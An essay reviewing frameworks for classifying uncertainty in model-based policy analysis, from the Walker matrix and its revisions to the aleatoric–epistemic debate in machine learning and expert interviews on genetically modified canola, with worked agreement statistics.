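These rules settle some of the earlier cases. The hydrologist's bounds on rainfall go under scenarios, whether or not the outcomes form a continuum. Refsgaard and colleagues also put numerical approximations and the model's resolution in space and time under technical uncertainty, so the modeller with the crude algorithm can mark that row.

Warmink, Booij and colleagues asked experts what contributes most to the uncertainty of models of the river Rhine. The experts named the discharge from upstream and the empirical equation for the roughness of the main channel as the largest influences on the modelled water levels. For studies of the effects of changes to the river, they named the depth data for the floodplain, the formulas for weirs and the way the model divides the floodplain's terrain into discrete pieces. The division of the terrain is hard to place in the 2003 matrix, because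 it is neither a bug nor a theory about the river, but it fits the 2007 definition of technical uncertainty. The roughness equation still has to be split, with its form under structure and its fitted constants under parameters.

Refsgaard and colleagues put external economic and political circumstances under context and external driving forces under inputs, so national income still fits both. They also say that more study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not stochastic uncertainty, their term for variability. By that rule, the medieval rainfall, which is unknown but no longer varies, belongs to neither category.

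The new column also creates an overlap. Suppose flood experts' estimates of the probability that a dike will fail range from 1% to 20%. One analyst may average the estimates and call the uncertainty statistical. Another may decide that the probabilities are in dispute and call it qualitative. A third may ignore the estimates and write scenarios with and without a breach. The 2007 rules favour the qualitative tag, but the analyst must still judge how much dispute warrants it.

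The matrix has three dimensions, and Refsgaard and colleagues admit that one could argue for placing the two natures inside each type of uncertainty. They keep the flat table for graphical reasons. If one input has statistical uncertainty due to variability and another has scenario uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, the row for inputs has marks in four columns, and it would look the same if the natures were swapped. Index numbers solve this as long as analysts use them.

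Refsgaard and colleagues want the modeller, the water manager and the stakeholders to identify and characterise the uncertainties together from the start. This may well reduce misunderstanding, but filling in one matrix as a group doesn't show whether the members would have classified the uncertainties the same way on their own. The paper is a guide to terms and methods, and the case for its rules is that they are clearer, not that there is evidence users apply them consistently.

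### Levels as answers to three questions

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, compared the existing variants of the matrix and proposed a new framework to reconcile them. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, a glossary for a Dutch research programme on climate adaptation, find it ironic that a framework meant to harmonise the field produced variants of its own. They attribute the variants to perceived shortcomings of the original and a perceived need to tailor it to particular fields.

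The new framework keeps location, level and nature as its dimensions. The table compares its levels and natures with those from 2003. The table uses the five levels in the 2011 glossary, which adapts them from the 2010 paper.

| Dimension | Walker and colleagues, 2003 | Kwakkel and colleagues, with levels as in the glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No column | Level 1, recognised uncertainty: the analyst admits to not being certain but does not measure the uncertainty |
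| Level | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2, shallow uncertainty: the analyst can list the possibilities and give probabilities |
| Level | Scenario uncertainty | Level 3, medium uncertainty: the analyst can list the possibilities and rank them by likelihood, but cannot say how much likelier one is than another |
| Level | Scenario uncertainty | Level 4, deep uncertainty: the analyst can list the possibilities but does not rank them |
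| Level | Recognised ignorance | Level 5, recognised ignorance: the analyst cannot list the possibilities and admits that a surprise may come |
| Nature | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Nature | Variability | Variability, under the name of ontological uncertainty |
| Nature | No column | Ambiguity |

Under the later rules, an analyst finds the level by asking whether they can list the possibilities, then whether they can assign them probabilities or, failing that, rank them. The 2003 definitions also depended on how well the analyst understood the mechanisms, and the two tests can conflict. A doctor may have excellent statistics on how often a drug works without knowing why it works. Walker and colleagues associate statistical uncertainty with relationships that scientists can describe well, so this case fits their definition awkwardly, but it is clearly level 2 under the later rules. The later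 scale also omits the division of ignorance into reducible and irreducible kinds, which removes the overlap between level and nature.

Splitting scenario uncertainty in two is also useful. A planner who thinks high economic growth is less likely than moderate growth knows more than one who has no view, but the 2003 matrix puts both cases in the same column.

Under the new levels, a small uncertainty can fit both level 1 and level 4. The glossary's example of level 1 is a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst changes a parameter by a small fraction. Someone who runs a flood model with 26 mm of rain and again with 34 mm is doing roughly this, but has also listed a range of possibilities without ranking them, which is level 4. The levels measure what an analyst can say about likelihoods, not the width of the range, so even an 8 mm difference in rainfall can count as deep uncertainty, odd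 as that seems.

The level numbers also differ between sources. In his farewell lecture in October 2011, Walker used level 3 for cases where several futures are plausible and nobody can assign probabilities. The glossary of the same year puts unranked futures at level 4 and reserves level 3 for futures that can be ranked. Walker's level 4, where people know only that they do not know, is level 5 in the glossary. A report that mentions "level 4 uncertainty" without a source could therefore mean either scale. Clearer rules should make analysts more consistent, but a review and a glossary cannot show that they do. Testing this would require several people to classify the same material.

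### Ambiguity as a third nature

The other addition concerns uncertainty about what the problem is. In *Uncertainty of a third kind*, Dewulf (2012) describes a conflict over water in the Guadiana river basin. Some people see the problem as insufficient supply, because agriculture needs water and farmers have a right to pump it. Others see it as excessive consumption, because farming disturbs a valuable wetland, farmers extract water illegally and nobody enforces the law. More data on the water table would not settle which account is right, and the uncertainty does not come from random variation either. Dewulf uses the term ambiguity for cases where several such frames exist at once, and he treats it as a third nature of uncertainty, alongside unpredictability and incomplete knowledge.

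Walker and colleagues had listed "ambiguities" with measurement error and limited data as related to epistemic uncertainty. Making ambiguity a third nature corrects this. The distinction can keep a decision maker from commissioning another study of an aquifer when the dispute is about who deserves the water. *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* also divides nature into epistemic uncertainty, ontological uncertainty and ambiguity, and describes ambiguity as a conflict between fundamentally different frames.

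Ambiguity is not clearly separate from the other two dimensions, however. Dewulf himself relates it to context uncertainty, which Walker and colleagues define partly by the framing of the issues. If every ambiguity belonged in the context row, labelling its nature as ambiguity would only repeat its location. But some ambiguities arise elsewhere, such as whether to measure traffic safety by deaths or injuries, so the label still adds information.

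The levels fit worse. Dewulf gives each nature its own range. Unpredictability runs from completely deterministic to completely chaotic, incomplete knowledge from perfect knowledge to total ignorance, and ambiguity from unanimous clarity to total confusion. The 2003 scale runs from determinism to total ignorance and has no point for disagreement between two camps about what the problem is. An analyst could list the two accounts of the Guadiana, but it would make little sense to give one of them a 60% probability of being the problem. Under the rules for levels, almost any ambiguity would then count as deep uncertainty, however mild the disagreement.

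The natures of uncertainty also affect one another in practice. *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (2018) covers two projects in ecological engineering, which uses natural processes for flood protection. It reports that unpredictability, incomplete knowledge and ambiguity were connected, although most accounts of policy projects present uncertainties as separate issues. An uncertainty entered under ambiguity may therefore result from one entered under incomplete knowledge, or vice versa, and separate columns do not record the connection.

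Revisions of the matrix differ in their third nature. In the typology in *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*, it is normative uncertainty. That typology also counts severity weights, which express how bad one illness is compared with another, among the parameters. Two analysts using different revisions could therefore agree that an uncertainty is neither epistemic nor due to variability and still give it different names.

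### Where do policymakers' weights belong?

The four locations in Walker's 2011 lecture are the system's external environment, the model of the system, the outcomes and the weights that policymakers attach to outcomes. The 2003 paper set these weights aside.

Unlike the 2003 rows, this list puts all the external conditions in one place, so analysts no longer have to decide whether national income belongs to context or inputs. Structure and parameters both fall within the model, so the snow in the river no longer changes rows. But analysts lose the guidance on where in the model to look. The list also has no separate location for framing the problem, although Walker says in the same lecture that formulating the problem is the key to a project's success.

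Including the weights as a location creates a new kind of repetition. Walker quotes a definition of deep uncertainty by colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that covers cases where the parties to a decision cannot agree on how to value the outcomes. If a council disagreed about how to weigh jobs against clean air, an analyst who combined the later schemes would tag the location as weights, the level as deep and the nature as ambiguity. Each tag is defensible, but all three record the same disagreement.

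The Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) handled values differently. Its *Uncertainty Matrix* keeps the two original natures and has separate columns for the backing of the knowledge (weak, fair or strong) and for how far choices depend on values (small, medium or large). *Quality in environmental science for policy* argues for going beyond the science in this way, because the significance of an uncertainty depends on more than the scientific content. With separate columns, analysts don't have to call a value judgement a kind of ignorance. But the columns create another overlap. Walker and colleagues define recognised ignorance partly by the weakness of the scientific basis, so an analyst who marks it will usually have to mark "weak" as well.

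PBL also gave expert judgement its own row. Its model row covers mental models as well as computer programs, so an expert's estimate could fall under either. To address this, PBL reserves the expert judgement row for contributions that context, models and data do not fully cover. This is a proper decision rule, because the analyst has to try the other rows first. PBL's treatment of data is less clear, because it has a row for data, including calibration data, but also lists input data under the model.

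### A list of unique uncertainties

Warmink and others address the problem earlier, when the analyst lists the uncertainties. In *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* (2010), they argue that the outcomes of different uncertainty analyses are rarely comparable because there are many frameworks. They adapted an existing framework to identify uncertainties more objectively. Two case studies, on hydraulic and fuzzy-set modelling for the Rhine and the Meuse, show how the method helps an analyst get an overview of the unique uncertainties in a model.

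Listing unique uncertainties is a good idea because it makes the analyst split a vague entry such as "rainfall" until each item is a single uncertainty. This would deal with the birth weights, the 100 units of rain under a faulty gauge and most of the uncertainty in the Rhine models. It would help less with the liberalisation of air travel or the soil in a changed climate, because each of these is already a single uncertainty, and only a rule about which row takes precedence could settle where it goes.

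The paper's larger claim is that the method makes uncertainty analyses of different models easier to compare. The case studies show that the method can produce an orderly list, but they do not show that different analysts would produce comparable lists. The way to test this is to give one model to two teams working independently, then count how many uncertainties appear on both lists and how many of those have the same tags.

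## Does a tag describe the uncertainty or the person assigning it?

If the two teams produced different tags, neither would necessarily have made a mistake, because a tag depends partly on the analysts' model, what they know at the time and what they accept as evidence. Walker and Marchau, introducing the 2003 paper, reported van Asselt's more general view that any typology of uncertainties depends on its context. She defined the type of an uncertainty as the way it appears in a particular context, and for the matrix that context is model-based decision support. This dependence matters to different degrees for nature, level and location.

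### Next week's rain

Walker and colleagues cited the view that separating lack of knowledge from variability is often a matter of convenience and judgement. They added that this judgement depends on the problem under study and the current state of knowledge, so they already allowed the nature tag to change over time.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the tag depend on the modeller. Writing about engineering models of risk and reliability, they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for variability) if the modeller sees none. By this test, two modellers who know of different instruments could correctly give the same uncertainty different tags.

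Suppose a water board wants to know whether it will rain next Wednesday. One analyst uses a model based on long-run averages. Decades of records show rain on 40% of days at this time of year, so her model gives a probability of 0.4. Another decade of records would barely change that figure, and nothing else in her model could improve the forecast, so she tags the uncertainty as variability.

Her colleague has a weather model that uses today's air pressure. Suppose that on half of all days the pressure pattern means a 0.7 probability of rain a week later, and on the other half it means a 0.1 probability. The average is still 0.4. Until he looks at the pressure chart, he doesn't know which pattern holds today. This part of his uncertainty is epistemic, because looking at the chart would remove it.

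The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which gives the size of each part. The first analyst's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, all of it variability. Under the weather model, the variance left once the analyst knows the pattern is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in one case and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the other, or 0.15 on average. The total is still 0.24, so the remaining three-eighths comes from not knowing the pattern and is epistemic. That part disappears once the analyst has read the chart, and a model that included humidity might divide the remainder again.

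Krayer von Krauss calls the yearly variation in rainfall irreducible because rain results from an overwhelming number of chaotic processes. Chaos does prevent anyone from forecasting the rain on a particular day ten years ahead, but forecasts over shorter periods can still be useful, so the tag depends on the date and the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the distinction is unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

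Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) draw a firmer line in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, holding that the two uncertainties have different sources and fundamentally different meanings. In their example of wind loads on a building, the wind itself is random, but engineers estimate the wind's long-term statistics from limited data, so their model of the randomness is epistemic. This is a fair description, and the rain example does not refute it, because some variation would remain in any model that a water board could run. But nobody can work out how much would remain without first choosing a model. Li and colleagues also stress that analysts must be very clear about their assumptions, so they disagree little in practice with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen.

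A report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, suggests that the ambiguity is unimportant if changing the tag would not affect what a decision maker learns from a study. This applies to a water board that has to decide today without a pressure chart, because the chance of rain is 0.4 in both models.

Engineers sometimes have to decide whether an uncertainty comes from variability or from lack of knowledge before they can calculate a risk. Suppose a low-lying area has ten pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing in a storm. If the failures come from variation that affects each pump separately, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the 10% expresses doubt about whether the pumps share a design fault that would make them all fail, the chance is 10%.

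### The dispute in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same distinction, usually under the names aleatoric and epistemic. It matters to them because, by convention, more training data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 question whether this division is coherent.

One complaint, made in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, is that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly contradict each other. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to a relationship that is really curved. No amount of data will make the line fit. The misfit is epistemic if aleatoric uncertainty means the error that even the best possible model would make, because a curve would remove the misfit. It is aleatoric if the term means the error that more data cannot remove from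 the chosen kind of model. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that whether such misfit counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen definitions and model classes.

Even the word "model" is ambiguous. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the usage of physicists and machine-learning researchers, physicists usually mean the physical theory and the simulation of their detector, while machine-learning researchers usually mean a trained system with adjustable parameters. A physicist and a computer scientist could therefore both report epistemic uncertainty about "the model" and mean different things.

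Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure of it. In his example, a system has to predict a label that equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All its training data come from a different region, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit. The usual measure is how much the prediction would improve, on average, if the system learned the hidden fact. Here that is one bit, which is all the uncertainty there is. But the usual definition counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data would remove it, and here no amount of training data helps, although a single observation from the region where the system must predict would remove the uncertainty completely.

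Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without specifying how they would collect the data. He therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different source of data would remove. At a dike, for example, engineers might read a river gauge for a century and learn nothing about a weak layer of clay underneath, whereas one borehole might find the layer.

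The matrix avoids the formal conflict because Walker and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that research may reduce, without specifying a kind of data. Young accepts that the definition and the measure agree if any source of data counts. But the epistemic tag is then less useful, because a ministry cannot tell from it whether to pay for more river gauges or for a drill.

Young also shows that a new observation can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and an observer has to predict the second coin. Learning how the first coin landed would not help, so by the usual measure all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Now a sensor reports whether the two coins match. The second coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the amount of uncertainty is unchanged. But learning the first coin would now settle the second, so by the same measure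 the tag changes from entirely aleatoric to entirely epistemic.

Assigning the tag with software does not necessarily remove human judgement. Practitioners often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks separately and measuring how much they disagree, but Young proves that this disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of the uncertainty. Under one kind of training, it shrinks to zero even though the epistemic uncertainty does not. Under another, it equals the random noise in the networks' starting values, on a scale the programmer sets.

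Researchers disagree about whether to keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) think two categories are too few for all the quantities that interest researchers, and they propose a framework based on decision theory instead. Others keep the distinction with qualifications. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as the pressure chart did for the rain. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, also uses the distinction but notes that not everyone thinks it relevant.

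Even in a field with formal definitions, people can compute different tags from the same situation. Policy analysts who apply the matrix from a one- or two-sentence definition have less guidance.

### Whose probabilities?

The level tag depends on whether there is a credible basis for assigning probabilities, and analysts disagree about what counts as one. An analyst who accepts subjective probabilities (degrees of belief) can treat almost any uncertainty as statistical. One who accepts only probabilities based on observed frequencies will often label the same uncertainty as scenario uncertainty or recognised ignorance.

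Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, argues for subjective probabilities using a method from the statistician Leonard Savage, who inferred beliefs from preferences. Someone who would rather receive $10,000 if France wins the football World Cup than if the United States wins considers a French win more probable. If the preferences meet some consistency conditions, the method also gives numerical probabilities. Suppose someone divides all the possibilities into 100 events that seem about equally likely. If a one-metre rise in sea level seems more probable than any 30 of them together but less probable than any 31, its probability for that person is about 0.3.

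Cooke objects to analysts saying they don't know the probability distribution, because this suggests that the distribution is a fact about the world that they have failed to discover. In his view, it is a degree of belief, which people can find out for themselves by introspection.

Analysts who refuse to assign probabilities often appeal to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. Cooke replies that they overlook Knight's remark that the terms objective and subjective probability could designate risk and uncertainty respectively. This seems right about Knight, but it does not settle the question for the matrix, because Walker and colleagues reserved the statistical column for uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately, and a number obtained by introspection might not do so.

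Cooke also thinks that some apparently deep uncertainty comes from careless language. His example is the social discount rate, which economists use to compare future costs with present ones. They often write it as ρ + η*G*, where ρ is how much society prefers the present to the future, η is its aversion to risk and *G* is the growth of consumption. Some economists estimate ρ and η from data, while others treat them as matters of value. Cooke would quantify uncertainty about society's preferences but not about a policy that decision makers choose. An analyst who has not settled whether ρ is a preference or a policy cannot sensibly assign it a level. He calls this confusion "shallow uncertainty", which is an unfortunate term because the 2011 glossary uses it for uncertainty with known probabilities.

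Supporters of the levels had already accepted part of this before Cooke wrote. In *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia article, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say that the extent of uncertainty in policymaking "clearly involves subjectivity", because it depends on how satisfied people are with existing knowledge. At their fourth level, analysts may be unable to rank the possible futures because nobody understands the mechanism, or because the decision makers cannot agree on a ranking. The second reason in effect answers Cooke, because a group may have no probability even if each member has a good one.

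The level tag can depend on who assigns it. In a 2013 study by Bamber and Aspinall, whose results Cooke reproduces, twelve experts gave probability distributions in 2012 for how much the Greenland ice sheet would add to sea level by 2100. The rise that each expert thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded ranged from 15 cm to 120 cm. For any one expert the uncertainty was statistical, but a coastal planner who received all twelve answers and had no reason to prefer one would have a set of scenarios.

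Cooke's method combines the experts' distributions, giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Performance on such questions varies widely. In a study of information security, the best expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer for nine questions out of ten, while the worst expert's contained it for one out of ten. In 45 of 62 expert studies, weighting by performance beat equal weighting on questions that researchers had not used to set the weights. This is good evidence for the method, though the test questions are usually not the ones that decision makers need answered.

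The method of combining the experts' estimates also affects the answer. For Greenland, the 5% value is about 80 cm with equal weights, about 60 cm when experts are weighted by their ratings of each other, and close to 30 cm when they are weighted by performance. An analyst who has chosen a method can properly call the uncertainty statistical, but other analysts may reject that choice. Cooke accepts that experts will differ where the science is unsettled. His objection refutes the claim that no probability exists, but it doesn't show that there is one everyone should accept.

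The objection is weaker against the column for recognised ignorance, because Savage's method requires a complete list of events and under recognised ignorance the list is incomplete. An analyst can add "something else" to the list and give it a 10% probability, but a planner can't use that figure to decide how high to build a dike.

The tag also depends on whose uncertainty it describes. Walker and colleagues take the modeller's view, while Krayer von Krauss defines level as the severity of the uncertainty from the decision maker's perspective. In the Greenland case, an expert who builds a model could follow Walker and colleagues and mark the statistical column, and a minister who has heard all twelve experts could follow Krayer von Krauss and mark the scenario column.

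Krayer von Krauss's definition is also hard to reconcile with another distinction he draws. He treats uncertainty as a property of knowledge, and quality as a relation between knowledge and its purpose. He cites estimates of how much firewood people in the Himalayas use, which varied by a factor of almost one hundred. All serious studies still agreed that there was an urgent problem, so the knowledge was uncertain but good enough for deciding whether to act. This uncertainty was not severe for the decision maker, so if severity set the level, the tag would describe quality as well. His definitions of the separate levels avoid this because they mention only outcomes and probabilities. Analysts would do better to use those definitions and record the importance of an uncertainty elsewhere.

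### Where the system ends

Location depends most openly on the analyst. Walker and colleagues say that the description of locations will vary with the model, and Krayer von Krauss adds that a cost-benefit analysis has different locations from an environmental impact assessment. He explains location with a fifteenth-century European world map, on which America would be a place of great uncertainty. But a map meant to show only Europe would have no such place. The mapmaker could record his doubt only as context uncertainty, by asking whether a map of Europe met his customers' needs.

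Extending a model's boundary can also change both the location and nature tags of an uncertainty at once. A flood model of a Dutch river may take the discharge at the German border as an input. A larger model might calculate that discharge from the rain that falls upstream. The uncertainty about the discharge then moves to the structure and parameters of the larger model, and rainfall becomes an input. If the analysts add a weather model to calculate the rainfall, part of the uncertainty about it changes from variability to epistemic.

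An uncertainty's location also depends on the decision maker's powers. A national fuel tax is a controllable input if the study is for the finance ministry, but not if it is for a town council. Neither problem is serious, because a reader who has a diagram of the model and knows who commissioned the study can usually see why the analysts chose a location.

### Declaring the model, the date and the evidence

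Defenders of the matrix can accept all of this, and their best reply is that the tags are still objective if analysts declare their model, the date and the evidence they used. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes this approach to the nature of uncertainty, defining aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that the modeller treats as irreducible within a chosen framework. It grants that a richer model may resolve some of the noise. Given the weather model and an unread pressure chart, every competent analyst will calculate 0.09 for the epistemic part of the variance and 0.15 for the rest, so the split is as objective as any other calculation.

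The reply also holds for most of the location dimension, except where the row definitions overlap. For nature, Young's result suggests that analysts should also state which kinds of research count. A tag such as "epistemic, and a borehole would reduce it" would give a decision maker much more information than "epistemic" alone.

The reply works less well for level. Two analysts may share a model, a date and the same twelve expert estimates, and still disagree about whether those estimates are a credible basis for probabilities. If they also declared a rule for combining the estimates, the rule would determine the tag, but the choice of rule, and therefore of scenario or statistical uncertainty, would still be a matter of judgement.

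Declaring a model also doesn't show whether it is adequate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* separates uncertainty about quantities inside a frame from uncertainty about whether the frame itself, with its variables, categories and class of model, is adequate. It calls the second kind ontological and cites the 2003 paper among its sources for the term, although Walker and colleagues mention "ontological" only as a name for variability. The distinction is still useful, because the Schiphol forecasters could have declared their model, date and evidence in full, and every tag would have been correct for a model in which passenger numbers depended on national income, whether or not that model was adequate.

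The rows for context and model structure exist to catch this kind of mistake, so analysts cannot fill them in by taking the declared model for granted. They have to compare it with models they did not build, and analysts who know of different alternatives will have different doubts. A reader can check a tag for inputs or parameters against the declared model, but to check one for context or structure, the reader also needs to know which alternatives the analysts considered and why they rejected them.

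## Did experts agree when they used the matrix?

Krayer von Krauss tried the matrix out on experts twice, in interviews about genetically modified crops. He simulated a review because he could not get access to people who were carrying out or reviewing an actual risk assessment. He took the experts through the concepts one at a time instead of having them fill in a table, because he did not want to intimidate or confuse them with new terms, and he recorded the levels and natures they chose. He supplied the locations himself in a diagram, so his results bear on only two of the matrix's three dimensions.

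### Seven experts on herbicide-tolerant canola

In the spring of 2003 he interviewed seven experts on canola, a type of rapeseed. Four were research scientists at Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, a government department. One worked at a Danish national laboratory, and one was a director at Bayer CropScience who had earlier worked for AgrEvo, the company that developed the crop in question. The seventh kept their affiliation private.

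The crop was Liberty Link canola, which AgrEvo had modified to survive the herbicide glufosinate. Regulators worried about weeds that the herbicide would not kill, namely volunteers (plants that grow from seed spilled at harvest) and hybrids between canola and its wild relatives. The US Department of Agriculture had concluded that the crop would not harm farming. The experts reviewed that conclusion, and for most of the interview they had to answer as if they were assessing the crop in 1996–98, when regulators first approved it.

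The interview began with the diagram, which traced causes and effects from growing the crop to possible damage to farming. Most of the experts thought it was complete, and nobody wanted to remove anything. One wanted to add seed contamination by pollen from canola that tolerates other herbicides. Another pointed out that farmers might plant more of the crop if it were more profitable.

The experts then identified two important assumptions behind the official conclusion. The first was that farmers had other ways to control the weeds and would use them, which the experts thought reasonable. The second was that hybrids would be too infertile to persist. The official assessment had presented this as a fact supported by data, but several experts called the evidence very weak. One mentioned data showing that fertility drops to 50–60% in the first generation of hybrids and then recovers to 90%.

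The experts then gave pedigree scores, which rate how well founded a piece of information is, using a table of verbal descriptions. They scored the evidence on seven topics from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria, including the quality of the method and how far researchers had checked the data against independent sources. Another criterion was how closely the thing measured resembled what assessors wanted to know. For the evidence on whether canola can cross with its wild relatives, the experts' scores on this criterion ranged from 0 (no clear relation) to 4 (a direct measure).

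The fourth part dealt with surprises and ignorance. Some experts said scientists knew very little about what happens to modified genes in soil or whether they could pass to microbes there. Others raised economic effects that the official assessment had ignored, such as lost exports to countries that restrict modified crops.

Krayer von Krauss asked for levels and natures only after all this. For level, the experts placed each main element of the diagram on a line from 0 (perfect knowledge) to 1 (total ignorance), divided into bands for statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance. They also placed each element on a line for sensitivity, which ran from 0, if a large change in the element would hardly affect the conclusion, to 1, if a small change would affect it greatly. He calculated each element's influence as the square root of the product of level and sensitivity,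 so a level of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8 would give an influence of about 0.63. Finally, the experts said whether each uncertainty came mainly from variability or from lack of knowledge.

On average, the experts gave the highest levels of uncertainty to the crop's ability to cross with wild relatives, the survival of its seeds in the soil and the fitness of the resulting weeds. But for most elements, the lowest and highest answers were far apart. Each expert's answers varied relatively little between elements. Some experts stayed near the statistical end of the scale throughout, and most stayed in the middle.

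This would happen if the answers depended more on the expert than on the element. Krayer von Krauss suggests that the experts may have had different perspectives on uncertainty. But he also mentions that they may have been anchoring, or staying close to the first number they gave, and that some may have ignored the bands and used a personal scale. He reports only each expert's average and spread, so readers of his thesis can't calculate how well the experts agreed on the level of each element.

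None of the seven experts seemed worried about unknown outcomes, which began at about 0.7 on the line. Yet some of them had just described the fate of modified genes in the soil as an area of ignorance, perhaps because the soil was not on the diagram and they never had to give it a level. Analysts who rate only the elements already in a model will miss ignorance about what the model leaves out, whatever scale they use.

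### The poker chips

Five of the seven interviews left time for a further test, in which Krayer von Krauss gave each expert 100 poker chips and asked how many they would spend to eliminate the uncertainty about each element completely. An expert who understood the questions should have allocated the most chips to the uncertainties with the greatest influence on the conclusion, provided that research could reduce them. For example, if an expert rated the influence of hybrid fitness at 0.6 and seed survival at 0.3, and both uncertainties came from lack of knowledge, fitness should have received about twice as many chips.

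Most experts did spend more on uncertainties they had called epistemic. Otherwise their chips did not match their ratings well.

The test is useful because it compares each expert's chips with the same expert's ratings. Disagreement between experts about how much scientists know about hybrids would not explain a mismatch between the two. Confusion over the terms would explain it, but so would other things. Krayer von Krauss notes that scientists see the research opportunities in their own field best and have an interest in pursuing them. He also chose the square-root formula himself, and an expert might sensibly combine level and sensitivity in a different way.

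### Five experts on gene silencing

He repeated the exercise in spring 2005 with a more basic scientific problem, transgene silencing, in which a plant does not express a gene that scientists have inserted into it. Biologists did not yet fully understand why this happens. The five experts were all academics, and two belonged to the same research group in Basel. He also consulted two people from a public-interest research organisation, but they did not feel expert enough on the subject to count as participants.

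He replaced the line that experts had used to give the level with verbal criteria scored from 0 to 5. The table gives the meaning of each score for one component of the diagram.

| Score | What the expert can say about the component's value | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value | Determinism |
| 1 | The range of possible values and their probabilities | Statistical uncertainty |
| 2 | The range, with the values ranked by plausibility | Scenario uncertainty |
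| 3 | The range, but no ranking | Scenario uncertainty |
| 4 | Some possible values, but not the limits of the range | Recognised ignorance |
| 5 | Nothing, since the expert cannot imagine the possible values | Recognised ignorance |

Kwakkel and colleagues later split scenario uncertainty into two levels using the same distinction that separates scores 2 and 3. For the structure of the whole model and of its three parts, the experts also scored how well scientists understood the theory and how much data they had.

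The diagram itself caused more disagreement this time. Most of the experts accepted its main processes but wanted to redraw the links between six of its eleven parts. For instance, the diagram showed a gene's position on the chromosome directly affecting silencing. One expert called this an educated guess and said there were firm findings against a major role for position. Another wanted to add a link from position to small RNA molecules. These disagreements were about biology, and the experts gave scientific reasons for them.

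The poker chips again matched the ratings poorly, though experts tended to spend more chips as the influence of epistemic uncertainties rose. Krayer von Krauss writes in his chapter on these interviews that the verbal criteria had no significant effect on consistency, but in his last chapter he sees a slight improvement that may be partly due to them. He gives no statistical test for either conclusion.

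The comparison could not have settled the matter anyway, because the subject and the experts had changed as well as the scale. He had also dropped the discussion of assumptions and evidence that prepared the canola experts for the question about levels, to make time for another exercise. If the verbal criteria helped and the missing preparation hurt, the two effects might have cancelled each other out.

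### Measuring agreement on the nature of uncertainty

Krayer von Krauss describes the spread of answers but does not measure how far the experts agreed. A suitable measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for researchers who sort texts and other material into categories. It compares the disagreement among people who judged the same item with the disagreement that would arise if their answers had nothing to do with the items:

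alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees, 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.80 and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

The correction for chance matters because raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two analysts each tag 90% of uncertainties as epistemic, but choose which ones at random. They would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but their alpha would be about 0 because their tags contain no information about which uncertainties are epistemic.

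The alphas that follow are new calculations from the tables in Krayer von Krauss's thesis, which does not report them. For the canola study, he gives the number of experts who chose each nature for each element. Some experts skipped subjects outside their field, so the totals differ. The last column of this table shows how many pairs of experts chose different natures. For example, six experts classified the choice of processes and split three to three, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 pairs disagree.

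| Element | Variability | Epistemic | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of processes | 3 | 3 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Choice of parameters | 5 | 1 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Weed and crop management | 6 | 1 | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Crossing with wild relatives | 2 | 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Seed survival in the soil | 4 | 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Fitness of the weeds | 2 | 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Response to other weed control | 3 | 2 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

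The observed disagreement is 46.5%, the average of the percentages weighted by the number of answers in each row. The disagreement expected by chance comes from pooling all 44 answers, 25 for variability and 19 for epistemic. Of the 946 possible pairs, 25 × 19 = 475 disagree, or 50.2%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.465/0.502, or about 0.07.

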